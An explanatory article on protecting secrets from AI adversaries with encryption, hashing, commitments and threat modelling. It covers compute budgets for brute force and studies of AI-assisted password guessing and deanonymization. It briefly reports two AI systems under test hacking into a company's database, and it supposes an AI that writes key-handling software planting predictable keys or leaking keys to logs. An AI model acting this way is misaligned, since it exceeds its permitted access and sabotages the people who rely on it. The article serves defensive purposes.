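# Keeping data and secrets from AI systems with cryptography

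## What encryption promises and what it leaves open

Cryptography is the study of methods that protect information from an adversary, who may intercept the information, copy it and attack it by any available means. For most of the field's history the adversary was a rival government or a thief, but it can now also be an AI system. For example, a hospital may want a commercial model to work on patient records without the model or its operator being able to read them, and the writers of an exam for language models want to keep the answers out of the models' training data. The adversary in such cases may be able to draw on all the published literature on cryptography, and to write and run its own attacks.

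Encryption is the oldest of these methods. An encryption algorithm uses a secret value, the key, to turn readable information (plaintext) into ciphertext, which looks like random data to anyone without the key. Decryption turns the ciphertext back into plaintext. A modern key is short, often 128 or 256 bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1), and one key can protect a whole disk. Encryption therefore replaces a large secret with a small one, the key, which someone still has to protect.

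Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt, so the two parties must share it beforehand. The standard example is AES, which was chosen in a public competition that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran from 1997 to 2000. Public-key encryption removes the need for a shared secret. The recipient generates a linked pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other, the private key, secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the private key can decrypt it.

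Public-key schemes usually carry very little data, because the sender uses one only to deliver a fresh symmetric key and then encrypts the message under that key. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) notes that most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, a NIST standard that delivers these keys for web traffic and is designed to withstand quantum computers. Public-key encryption is more exposed than symmetric encryption, which has no published key. A published key is mathematically tied to its private key, so anyone with enough computing time could work out the private key from it.

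Hash functions and digital signatures are closely related to encryption. A hash function uses no key and turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a digest. Anyone can compute an input's digest, but the only way to find an input that matches a given digest should be to try inputs one by one, and nobody should be able to find two inputs with the same digest. Digital signatures use a key pair in the opposite way from encryption, with the private key signing a message and the published key checking the signature. A valid signature shows who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't hide the message.

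All of these tools follow a rule that the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in the 19th century: a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon put it as "the enemy knows the system". Designs leak because people take devices apart and employees change jobs, and a leaked design takes years to replace, while a leaked key takes seconds. The principle matters a good deal when the adversary is a language model. Access to every textbook and the encryption program's full source code gives the model only information that was already assumed to be public. But a home-made code, or text reversed and spelled in an odd alphabet, protects a secret only until the adversary works out the method.

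### The indistinguishability game

Encryption must do more than stop an adversary from recovering the whole plaintext. A scheme that revealed half of every message would meet that requirement, as would one that revealed whether a medical result was positive but hid the patient's name. Cryptographers therefore define secrecy by a security game, a formal contest between the adversary and a challenger, which is a program that plays the honest user. The usual minimum standard is indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack (IND-CPA). For symmetric encryption, the game runs as follows.

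1. The challenger generates a random key and keeps it.
2. The adversary submits any plaintexts it likes and receives their ciphertexts, as many as its running time allows.
3. The adversary submits two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
4. The challenger flips a coin to choose b = 0 or b = 1, encrypts m_b, and returns the ciphertext.
5. The adversary may ask for more encryptions, including those of m₀ and m₁ themselves, and then states its guess for b.

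The rules favor the adversary, which wrote both messages and has to find only one unknown bit: which of the two was encrypted. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, who introduced this approach in 1982, showed that a scheme that passes the test hides every partial fact about the plaintext that an efficient algorithm could extract, apart from its length.

A scheme that always turns the same plaintext into the same ciphertext loses the game, because the adversary can ask for the encryption of m₀ in the last step and compare it with the ciphertext it was given. Secure encryption therefore has to mix in fresh randomness each time. With public-key encryption, the adversary doesn't need to ask, because it can encrypt any message itself with the published key. In stronger games, which model chosen-ciphertext attacks, the adversary can also submit ciphertexts for decryption, except the one it is trying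 to identify.

A coin flip wins the game half the time, so the measure of success has to be what the adversary achieves beyond that. Wu, in *Cryptographic Definitions*, a set of university course notes, gives the usual formula for a related game, and it carries over directly:

advantage = | Pr[the guess is 1 when b = 0] − Pr[the guess is 1 when b = 1] |

An adversary that guesses blindly has advantage 0, and one that is always right has advantage 1. If it wins 51% of the time for each value of b, its advantage is 0.02. A scheme is secure when every efficient adversary has negligible advantage. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the key length, and "negligible" means the advantage shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the key length.

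Those statements describe growth, but a deployed cipher has one fixed size, so people measure its security in bits. A cipher has n bits of security if the best known attack needs about 2^n operations, so each further bit doubles the work. A machine that performs 10^18 operations a second would need about ten trillion years for 2^128 operations and about forty years for 2^90. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a collection of code-breaking tasks for AI models, uses 2^90 to illustrate a theoretical break. An attack of 2^90 operations on a scheme designed to provide 128 bits of security refutes the designers' claim, though hardly anyone could run it. Because the number of bits reflects only the attacks people have found so far, it can only go down.

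An adversary with unlimited time could try every possible key, and for a long message, normally only one would produce sensible text. Short keys can therefore provide only computational security, which is secrecy against adversaries with limited computing power. Information-theoretic security holds against any amount of computing power because the ciphertext contains no usable information about the plaintext. Its strict form, Shannon's perfect secrecy, requires a key as long as the message. Nearly all encryption in use relies on computational security.

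### Proofs, and the problem underneath them

Cryptographers often call a scheme "provably secure" when they have proved a conditional statement about it, using a method called reduction. Suppose an efficient adversary wins the game with a real advantage. The proof describes a second program that turns an instance of a well-known hard problem into a public key and a ciphertext, runs the adversary on them, and uses the adversary's answer to solve the problem. So if no efficient program can solve the problem, no efficient adversary can gain that advantage.

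Much recent public-key encryption relies on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The problem is to find a secret list s of n whole numbers from many published linear equations. Each equation has random coefficients and a small random error added to its result. The arithmetic is modulo a prime p, so numbers wrap round at p as hours do on a clock. With p = 101 and the secret (7, 20), the equation 30s₁ + 4s₂ should give 88, but the published value might be 89. Without the errors, s could be found by elimination, which subtracts multiples of one equation from another until a single unknown is left. With the errors, each subtraction adds more error. Regev (2024), in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*, a later copy of the 2005 work, calculates for the simplest case, p = 2, that elimination ends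 in a guess better than a coin flip by only about 2^−n, so the solver must repeat the whole procedure an exponential number of times. In this plain version, all coefficients are independent. Structured versions, called Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, draw one list of coefficients and obtain the next equations by rotating it and changing the sign of each number that wraps round, so n numbers replace n².

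Regev's encryption scheme is an example of security by reduction. The public key is a list of linear equations modulo p in a secret s, each with a small error. To encrypt one bit, the sender adds up a random selection of these equations, which gives a new equation with a somewhat larger error. If the bit is 1, the sender also adds about p/2 to the right-hand side. The recipient uses s to compute what the right-hand side would be without any error, then checks whether the actual value is off by a little, which means the bit is 0, or by about p/2, which means it is 1.

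The proof replaces the right-hand sides in the public key with random numbers. The ciphertext then reveals almost nothing about the bit, so every adversary's advantage is nearly zero. An adversary that does well with the real key could therefore distinguish equations with errors from random numbers, and Regev shows that any method of doing so is enough to recover s. His main theorem is that an efficient method for solving learning with errors would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest distance between points in any lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The random instances used in encryption are therefore hard if quantum computers cannot efficiently approximate this distance in the hardest lattices.

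The reductions rely on the lattice problem being hard, which nobody has proved. Regev writes that the only evidence against a fast quantum algorithm is that nobody knows one that beats ordinary algorithms, and adds in a footnote that, if forced to guess, he would side with the conjecture that no fast one exists. Every other public-key scheme also relies on an unproved assumption. Proving any short-key encryption secure would settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether finding the solution to a problem can be much harder than checking one, which has been an open question since the early 1970s. The reductions can also contain mistakes. Fluri and colleagues report that an AI model exposed an error in the published proof for KINDI, a former candidate in NIST's competition for quantum-resistant schemes.

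Events in autumn 2026 showed how a trusted hardness assumption can fall. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, concerns a standard puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to find values that satisfy every condition in a long list, where each condition involves three true-or-false variables. The hypothesis is that the worst-case time to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic released preprints, produced by their AI models, with algorithms whose running time grows slightly more slowly. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, treat the hypothesis as false and estimate that hundreds if not thousands of published results relied on it. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) is more cautious, saying only that the preprints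 "claim to refute" it.

No encryption standard rests directly on this hypothesis, and the new algorithms are useless in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives a bound by which methods of Anthropic's type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, while the observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that even the better version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that a standard is not yet broken when an assumption is weakened. Still, researchers had relied on this hypothesis for 27 years, and it too was unproven.

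Unlike the plain version, the structured versions of learning with errors need the assumption that their regular pattern does not help an attacker. ML-KEM relies on this assumption. The official security analysis of Kyber, the design behind ML-KEM, justified it on the grounds that the best known attacks did not use the structure, in a passage that the cr.yp.to blog (2026) quotes and criticises. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that does use the structure. However, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a review group of cryptographers, says that the algorithm would need vastly more resources than older attacks on the standard as deployed.

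### What the definition covers and what it does not

The security definition covers all efficient adversaries, where an adversary is an algorithm. A language model, together with its tools and the scripts it writes, is an algorithm, so the definition applies to it if it stays within the computing budget. This holds whether the model reaches its guess by search, by spotting patterns or by what one might call reasoning, because the reduction runs the adversary as a sealed component and uses only its answers. A model that broke Regev's scheme by reasoning could therefore be used to solve learning with errors.

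Fluri and colleagues have in effect run the security game with AI models as the attackers. An agent receives a scheme's source code and writes an attack script, while a separate program holds all the secrets and answers only the permitted queries. The attack counts if the script wins again with fresh randomness. Models won many of these games, mostly against designs that NIST had not selected. These wins show that the broken schemes don't meet the security definition, not that the definition itself is flawed.

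So the definition already covers intelligent adversaries, but nobody can be certain that a given scheme meets it. The definition also covers algorithms that nobody has found yet, so if one of them can break a scheme, the scheme has been insecure from the start. Once that algorithm was found, anyone who had kept copies of old ciphertexts could use it to decrypt them. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of CIRG whom Knodel quotes, concludes that cryptography "cannot depend solely on the hope that our existing assumptions survive AI".

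An adversary can sometimes guess a message even when the encryption scheme is flawless. Encryption guarantees that the ciphertext adds nothing to what the adversary already knew, but the adversary may have known a great deal. If the plaintext is the answer to a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time without looking at the ciphertext, and a model that can solve the question is right more often. The risk is greater when the adversary can check its guesses. For example, if someone publishes the digest of a four-digit code, an adversary can recover the code by hashing all 10,000 candidates, which takes a fraction of a second.

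The game also assumes that the challenger holds the key and the adversary sees only what the challenger returns. If an AI agent can read a configuration file that contains the key, this assumption fails and the agent does not need to attack the cipher. Ordinary programming mistakes can have the same effect. Boneh and Shoup (2016) call cryptography "highly brittle" in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, and warn that a single error in a specification or a program can make the most secure system completely insecure.

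The guarantee also does not cover information that the game leaves out of the adversary's view, such as how long a computation took, how much power it drew, or who wrote to whom and when. The game requires m₀ and m₁ to have equal length because practical encryption does not hide length unless someone pads the messages. With many common ciphers, the ciphertext grows byte for byte with the plaintext, so an encrypted "yes" is one byte longer than an encrypted "no". An observer who knows that the reply is one or the other can tell which from the length, without breaking the cipher.

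## Stating the secret, the AI system's position and its computing budget

A hospital could encrypt all its patient records and still hand them to a commercial model in readable form, because an ordinary model needs plaintext. To avoid this kind of mistake, security engineers write a threat model before they choose any tool. A threat model is a short statement of what is secret, who the adversary is, what the adversary can see and do, and what resources it has. When the adversary is an AI system, the statement should specify exactly what is secret, from which system, for how long, and who must still be able to read it.

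Usually the secret is the content of a document, which encryption is designed to protect. But sometimes the secret is that the document exists, and a file of random-looking data on a disk reveals that. The owner then has to keep the ciphertext out of sight or hide it in an ordinary file such as a photograph, a technique called steganography. A whistleblower may publish the content and want to hide only their name. Encryption can't help with that, because the text is public and a model can compare its style with signed writing. The secret can also be a key. A leaked key exposes everything encrypted under it, but a key is also the easiest secret to make unguessable, because a computer can pick it at random.

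"The AI system" may mean the model, the company that runs it, or both. A hospital that wants to keep records out of the company's logs and away from its staff needs different tools from one that wants to keep them from the model too. Later models can attack saved ciphertexts, so the threat model has to cover the strongest system likely to appear while the secret still matters. Exam answers may matter for two years and a diagnosis for a lifetime, and secrets that matter for longer need a larger security margin.

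Every reader needs the key, and the key can leak from any computer where a reader uses it. If the public must be able to read a page, encryption cannot keep it from models, because a web crawler can fetch whatever a visitor can.

For an exam, the finished statement might be: "The answers to these 500 questions, but not the questions, must stay secret from every model, including models with web access, until the end of 2029. Four graders must be able to read the answers on their own computers." Under these requirements, symmetric encryption is enough, the questions can stay in plaintext, and no grader should run an AI agent that can open files on the computer that holds the key.

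### Five positions

The tools that still work depend on where the AI system stands in relation to the data.

| Position of the AI system | What it has to work with | Tools that remain useful |
|---|---|---|
| It holds only ciphertext | The ciphertext, its length and the public design of the cipher | Any sound encryption; padding to hide the length |
| It was trained on data that includes the ciphertext | Possibly a memorized copy, plus whatever else was in the training data | Sound encryption under a key that nobody has published; canary strings, if developers filter for them |
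| It is an agent with search and code execution | Anything it can download, decryption software, and machines to run guesses on | Sound encryption under a random key stored out of its reach; limits on its files and network |
| It is the service that processes the data | The plaintext, unless the owner goes beyond ordinary encryption | Homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation, secure enclaves; removing details before sending |
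| It helps to write or run the software that holds the keys | The keys themselves, or the chance to weaken them | Separate hardware for keys, independent review of the code, splitting a key among several holders |

Standard encryption is designed to protect data from a system that holds only ciphertext, such as a model given a stolen encrypted backup disk. Such a system is in almost exactly the position of the attacker in cryptographers' security game.

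If the encryption is secure, training a model on the ciphertext should teach it nothing about the plaintexts, because a training run that did so would itself be an adversary that wins the security game. But the owner can no longer withdraw the ciphertext after training, and the same training data may contain the password or an unencrypted copy. A canary string, a unique marker placed in a document, lets developers find the document and leave it out of training, but it doesn't hide anything from developers who ignore it.

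An agent can look for whatever it needs to decrypt a file. Some people publish an encrypted file with its password on the same page, which stops crawlers that only collect text, but an agent that can read the page and run a decryption program can open the file. Encryption still works against an agent if the key is random and the agent can't reach it, so the owner also has to control which files, accounts and machines the agent can use.

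A service that processes data normally receives the plaintext, even when the connection is encrypted against eavesdroppers. Homomorphic encryption lets the service compute on ciphertexts without decrypting them. Multi-party computation divides the work among several parties, none of which sees the others' inputs. A secure enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a computer, is meant to stop the machine's operator from reading the data, but a model running inside the enclave still reads it. An enclave could therefore suit a hospital that distrusts the company but trusts the model.

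An AI system that writes or runs the software around the keys could copy a key into a log file or generate keys from a predictable starting value. A key generated from such a value can be 128 bits long and pass every ordinary test, yet still be one of a few thousand possibilities. In 2006, a maintainer of the Debian operating system accidentally limited its encryption software to 32,768 possible starting values for each type of key, and nobody announced the flaw until 2008. An AI system that introduced such a flaw on purpose could find the keys almost at once.

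One system can occupy several of these positions and move between them. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that in July 2026 two AI systems under test hacked into a company's database. The threat model should therefore assume the most powerful position the system could plausibly reach, even if its operator assigned it a weaker one.

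### The brute-force budget

The last item in the threat model is how much computing the adversary can do. The simplest attack on a cipher is brute force, which means trying keys one after another. On average, the adversary finds the right key after trying half of them, so a 128-bit key takes about 2^127 trials.

Training runs are among the largest computations that AI companies carry out, so we can measure a key search against them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in the industry, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 2^88.7. If testing one key takes 2^10 operations, about a thousand, a run of that size could test 2^78.7 keys. This assumption favors the adversary, because AI chips are designed to multiply matrices and run ciphers poorly. Even so, the expected search of 2^127 keys would take 2^127 / 2^78.7 = 2^48.3 such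 runs, or about 350 trillion.

A newer estimate is twice as high. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hardware reports are consistent with this figure. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran 100,000 processors for 90 to 120 days. Assuming each performed 10^15 useful operations a second, the total would be 0.8 to 1.0 × 10^27 operations. A run of 10^27 operations (2^89.7) could test 2^79.7 keys, so the search would take about 170 trillion runs. Infobae puts the operating cost of one run at $500 million to $1 billion, so the search would cost about 10^23 dollars, roughly a billion times the world's annual economic output.

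Even with every AI chip in the world, the search would take about 370 billion years, 27 times the age of the universe. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the world's stock in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth continues, the search time would be nearer 120 billion years with the chips available at the end of 2026. A single company would need far longer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, for example, used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

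According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which reduces a key's protection by about 2.3 bits a year. At that pace, in about 20 years a single training run would use enough compute to find a 128-bit key. But much of the growth comes from spending, and the same source reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. The trend will have to slow long before the 20 years are up, because by then one run would cost around 10^20 dollars, about a million times the world's present yearly output.

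The assumed number of operations per trial also matters little. If specialized chips could test a key with one operation instead of a thousand, the search would still take as much computation as 170 billion Astra runs. A quantum computer could shorten the search with Grover's algorithm, which is a reason to choose longer keys for secrets that must stay protected for a long time.

The following table gives average search times for short keys at 2^10 operations per trial. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known data center, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s.

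| Key length | One H100 chip | Largest known data center |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | half a second | under a microsecond |
| 64 bits | 109 days | 6 seconds |
| 128 bits | 5.5 × 10^18 years | 3.7 × 10^12 years |

US export rules held many products to 40-bit keys in the 1990s, and such a key now gives no protection. A 64-bit key takes 2^24 (about 17 million) times as much work to break. One processor would need 109 days, which would cost between $6,600 and $9,200 at the $2.50 to $3.50 an hour that Infobae assumes. Even if real cipher code ran a hundred times slower than assumed, the search would cost less than a million dollars, which a company or a government could easily pay. Going from 64 to 128 bits multiplies the work by 2^64, about 18 billion billion.

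A language model would test the keys by writing and running a short program, because testing them by generating text would take far more computation. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 200 billion operations for each word or piece of a word it produces, while a short program can test a key with far fewer. The computing budget in the threat model should therefore be based on the hardware on which the system can run code. For an agent on one rented computer, that hardware provides a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it.

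More computing power does not by itself threaten a 128-bit key if the key is random and nobody knows an attack on the cipher that is much faster than trying keys.

### Three routes that remain

A capable system that can't search all the keys could still find a better algorithm, make a better guess, or get around the cipher.

To break a 128-bit key with as much computation as GPT-6 Astra's training run, an algorithm would have to use about 2^47 times fewer operations than brute force. Smaller savings can matter for weaker designs, and some attacks once considered theoretical are becoming practical. A theoretical break that takes 2^90 simple operations now needs about as much arithmetic as training Astra did.

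AI models have begun to find such algorithms. The models that Fluri and colleagues tested found a previously unknown way to recover the key of SpoC, a cipher that also detects tampering, by exploiting a flaw in its design. Anthropic's lattice algorithm of 30 November 2026 came from unreleased Claude models, according to the company's statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduces in full. Anthropic tried and failed to extend the method into a practical threat to widely deployed schemes. The reviewers interviewed in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) said the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 quantum bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

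That result concerns public-key encryption, not symmetric ciphers such as AES. But an adversary that breaks the public-key scheme used to deliver a 128-bit key can read the key, so its length doesn't protect it. The chip counts and budgets available for a brute-force attack can be roughly projected some years ahead, but nobody can calculate when someone will find a better algorithm for breaking public-key encryption, or whether one exists.

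An adversary that tries likely secrets first avoids most of the search, because people rarely choose secrets at random. If a program derives a 128-bit key from a password, and the password is among the billion most likely ones, the adversary has at most a billion keys to try. At the speed assumed above, one chip would try them all in about a millisecond.

An attacker can get round a cipher by taking the key or the plaintext from the devices and people that handle them, and this is already cheap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser. It worked backwards from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 per version. A browser decrypts the pages it displays, so an attacker who controls one may be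 able to read them without breaking the encryption. On these figures, building a working attack on a browser with over 200 million users costs less than searching for a single 64-bit key.

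## Testing whether the secret can be guessed

Most secrets are easier to guess than a random 128-bit key. Names, diagnoses, passwords and exam answers come from much shorter lists of possibilities, some far more likely than others. So before choosing an algorithm, the owner of a secret should estimate how quickly an adversary would guess it.

### Min-entropy

Cryptographers measure this with min-entropy. If the adversary's best single guess is right with probability p, then

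min-entropy = −log₂ p

A random 128-bit key has 128 bits of min-entropy, and the answer to a four-option question has at most 2. The formula uses only the most likely value because a sensible adversary guesses that first. Shannon entropy averages over all possible values, so it can make a secret seem harder to guess than it is. For example, if a file contains the word "none" half the time and a random 128-bit number otherwise, its Shannon entropy is 65 bits, but its min-entropy is 1 bit because an adversary that guesses "none" is right half the time.

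The probability p depends on what the adversary already knows. To a stranger, the name of someone's first school may be one of 100,000 possibilities (about 17 bits), but a model that has read it in an old interview can name it at once. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) describes how a language model could collect facts about a victim from social media without human help, and how an attacker could train a model to rank passwords by how likely the victim is to choose them. The names of anonymous authors can also be guessed. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) extrapolates that its attack would still identify about 35% of users among a million candidates, with 90% of its guesses correct. When the adversary's guess has a 90% chance of being correct, the name has only about 0.15 bits of min-entropy, compared with 20 bits for a name picked at random from a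 million.

Partial leaks also lower min-entropy. *Tail exponents of conditional guesswork via the method of types* (2026) considers a password whose characters are drawn independently from a set of 100 symbols, and an attacker who has learned about half the password's characters. In its example, the most likely symbol appears about 12% of the time, so the attacker gets any one character right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.56, which leaves 0.83 bits of min-entropy per character. The password needs about 24 characters to limit the attacker's chance of success in a small number of guesses to one in a million. Real passwords are easier to guess because their characters depend on one another, so anyone who sees "passw" can fill in the rest. Knowing a single character is enough to double an attacker's success rate, according to *Success Rates Doubled with Only One Character* (Zou, Wang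 and Duan, 2026).

The owner can roughly test a secret by giving a capable model everything public about it, in a setting that the adversary can't see, and asking for the model's thousand best guesses. The owner then searches the list for the secret, without ever showing the secret to the model. If the secret is on the list, it is too weak for any use in which the adversary can check guesses. If it isn't, the test proves little, since a later model or an adversary with more documents may do better. The owner can calculate the min-entropy, instead of estimating it, only if a machine picks the secret at random.

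### Why a bare hash does not hide a name

Suppose someone publishes a name's digest under SHA-256, a standard hash function, so that they can later prove they knew the name today. As with the digest of a four-digit code, the adversary can hash every candidate until one matches. With 8 billion people alive, there are about 2^33 names to try. *Watch and Crack* (2026), a study of passwords typed in view of smart glasses, assumes 10^10 guesses a second against a fast hash, a rate one high-end graphics card can reach with SHA-256. At that rate, trying every name takes 0.8 seconds, and trying ten spellings of each takes 8 seconds. If context narrows the candidates to the 5,000 employees of one company, the search takes half a microsecond.

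To keep an adversary from guessing the name, the owner can pick a random 128-bit number r and publish the digest of r followed by the name. As long as r stays secret, the adversary has to guess r and the name together, which takes up to 2^161 trials. Cryptographers call this digest a commitment because it fixes the name without revealing it.

1. Write out the message m in its final form, because changing a single character changes the digest.
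2. Generate a fresh r with the operating system's cryptographic random number generator. A number that a person or a language model makes up is too predictable.
3. Compute c = SHA-256(r ‖ m), where ‖ means that m follows directly after r. Always use the same length for r, so that nobody can later claim a different split between the two.
4. Publish c somewhere that lets others confirm the date.
5. Keep r and m out of the adversary's reach, with a backup, since nobody can open the commitment without r.
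6. To reveal the message, publish r and m. Anyone can then recompute the digest and compare it with c.

The owner can't switch to another name afterwards, because that would require finding two inputs with the same digest. Each message needs its own r. If an examiner commits to 500 multiple-choice answers with the same r, opening one commitment reveals r, and the adversary can then find each of the other 499 answers in a few guesses.

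People often call r a salt, but the word means something different in password databases, where the salt is stored in readable form next to the digest. That salt forces an attacker to search separately for each user instead of for all users at once, but it doesn't protect a single guessable secret.

Deterministic encryption fails in the same way. Some databases encrypt a field so that equal values always give equal ciphertexts, which allows searches without decryption. If the scheme uses a published key, the adversary can encrypt all 8 billion names and look for a match. If the key is secret, the adversary may still be able to add records, for example by registering as a patient, and compare the new ciphertexts with the stored ones. It can also count how often each ciphertext appears. In a column of blood types, the most frequent ciphertext almost certainly stands for the most frequent blood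 type. Using fresh randomness in every encryption prevents these attacks but makes the field harder to search.

### How well models guess passwords

Attackers had good lists of candidate passwords long before language models existed, because people reuse passwords. *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (Li and Wang, 2026) cites research in which 20% to 59% of users reuse an existing password unchanged and 21% to 33% slightly modify an old one.

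How much a language model adds depends mostly on its training data. In *When Intelligence Fails*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested three small open models with no special training on passwords. They gave the models profiles of 20,000 invented users, with details such as names, birthdates and hobbies, and allowed ten guesses per user. No model guessed more than 1.5% of the passwords, while a rule-based guesser reached either 21.9% or 33.07% (the paper gives both figures). This is weak evidence about capable systems, because the largest model had about 1.1 billion parameters and a program made up the users, so the guessing rules may have resembled the program's own.

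Models trained on leaked passwords do far better. *MAYA* (2025) is a benchmark of password-guessing models. In its tests, PassGPT, which uses the same kind of network as modern chatbots, guessed close to 40% of rare passwords, and FLA, an older and simpler neural network, guessed close to 50%. Only these two kept a substantial success rate on passwords longer than eight characters. Zou, An and Wang fine-tuned larger models for the task in *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* (2025) and report that these beat the best rival method by 13% to 36% in one setting. Their released code, *Artifact for our paper*, also covers attacks that start from a victim's personal details or from a password the victim used elsewhere.

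Such models are of almost no help in guessing random passwords. *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards* (2026) tested an attack that reconstructs typing from the sound of the keys, then uses a language model to correct the result. The model raised the share of exact matches by 8 to 12 percentage points for human-style passwords, with an estimated entropy of 28 to 34 bits, but by at most 2 to 3 points for random strings of 52 bits or more. *Watch and Crack* found a similar difference with video. An attacker who combined the footage with knowledge of common passwords could crack human-chosen passwords of up to 16 characters in hours to days, but had to rely mainly on the footage for passwords from a password manager.

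A service that stores passwords can make each guess take more time and memory. Argon2, which won an open competition for password hashing in 2015, fills a large block of memory for every guess, so a graphics card can't run millions of guesses at once. At a common setting of 64 megabytes, a card with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold about 1,200 guesses at a time. If it completes 1,000 a second, it is ten million times slower than with SHA-256, which adds about 23 bits of work. The table gives the time one card needs to try every candidate.

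| Secret | Possible values | SHA-256, 10^10 guesses a second | Argon2, 1,000 guesses a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit code | 10^4 | 1 microsecond | 10 seconds |
| Human-style password, 28 bits | 2.7 × 10^8 | 0.03 seconds | 3 days |
| One name among 8 billion | 8 × 10^9 | 0.8 seconds | 93 days |
| Six random words from a list of 7,776 | 2.2 × 10^23 | 700,000 years | 7 trillion years |

Slow hashing multiplies the time of every search by the same factor, and that factor can't grow much because honest users also have to wait. Even with Argon2, an attacker with 1,000 cards can try all 8 billion names in little more than two hours. Slow hashing helps much more when the secret is six random words. At these rates, a data center with 1.5 million cards would need about half a year to try every combination against SHA-256 and nearly 5 million years against Argon2.

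Slow hashing also makes good guesses more useful. A model that takes a millisecond to produce a candidate is useless for most of a search against SHA-256, because the card could have tested ten million candidates in that time. When each test takes a millisecond, the model adds relatively little time. If its ranking puts the right password a thousand times nearer the top, it cancels 10 of the 23 bits that slow hashing added. *ARMOR* (2026), a scheme for strengthening stored passwords on older systems, has a similar limit. It makes the attacker guess a chain of transformations as well as the password. But an attacker who knew the design and had the full list of 14 million leaked passwords recovered all of them after about 3.9 × 10^10 combinations.

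### How much ciphertext gives the message away

The adversary may be able to check its guesses about an encrypted text without a digest, because a decryption that reads as sensible English is probably the right one. In 1949 Shannon worked out how much ciphertext this check requires. His result is easiest to see for simple substitution, a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout the message.

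The key is one of 26! rearrangements of the alphabet, which is about 4 × 10^26, or 2^88.4. A random letter carries log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits of information, but a letter of English carries only about 1.5, because the letters around it make it partly predictable. The difference, 3.2 bits, is the redundancy. Of the 2^(4.7n) possible strings of n letters, only about 2^(1.5n) are meaningful, so a wrong key yields a meaningful text with a probability of about 2^(−3.2n). The expected number of wrong keys that still give sensible text is therefore

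2^88.4 × 2^(−3.2n) = 2^(88.4 − 3.2n)

This number falls to one at n = 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters, which Shannon called the unicity distance. Many readings fit a ciphertext much shorter than this, and no adversary, however intelligent, can tell from the ciphertext alone which is right. When the ciphertext is much longer, only one reading fits, so the message stays secret only if finding that reading takes too much work.

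Messages encrypted with modern ciphers pass this point almost immediately. English text is normally stored at 8 bits per character but carries only about 1.5 bits of information, so its redundancy is 6.5 bits per character and the unicity distance of AES with a 128-bit key is about 20 characters. Beyond that length, AES provides only computational security. A reader who knows the context needs even less ciphertext. If a model can predict a message so well that each letter carries only 0.5 bits, the unicity distance for simple substitution drops from 28 letters to 21.

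### An 1809 cipher and a patient reader

In March 1809, shortly before Austria's invasion, Napoleon's stepson Eugène sent General Marmont in Dalmatia an encrypted letter about the positions of French and allied troops. It remained unread for 217 years. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* reports that Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one image and one prompt, and that the model finished decoding the letter six hours later.

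The cipher was homophonic, meaning that a common letter had several signs, which hides the letter frequencies that codebreakers usually count. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours*, Astra sorted about 1,300 handwritten marks into 155 signs and linked the document to a partial key that a historian had catalogued, which covered 33 letter values. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours* reports that Astra used its own simulated-annealing solver for the rest. Such a solver starts with a rough key, makes small random changes and keeps those that make the text look more like the expected language. It occasionally accepts a worse key to avoid getting stuck.

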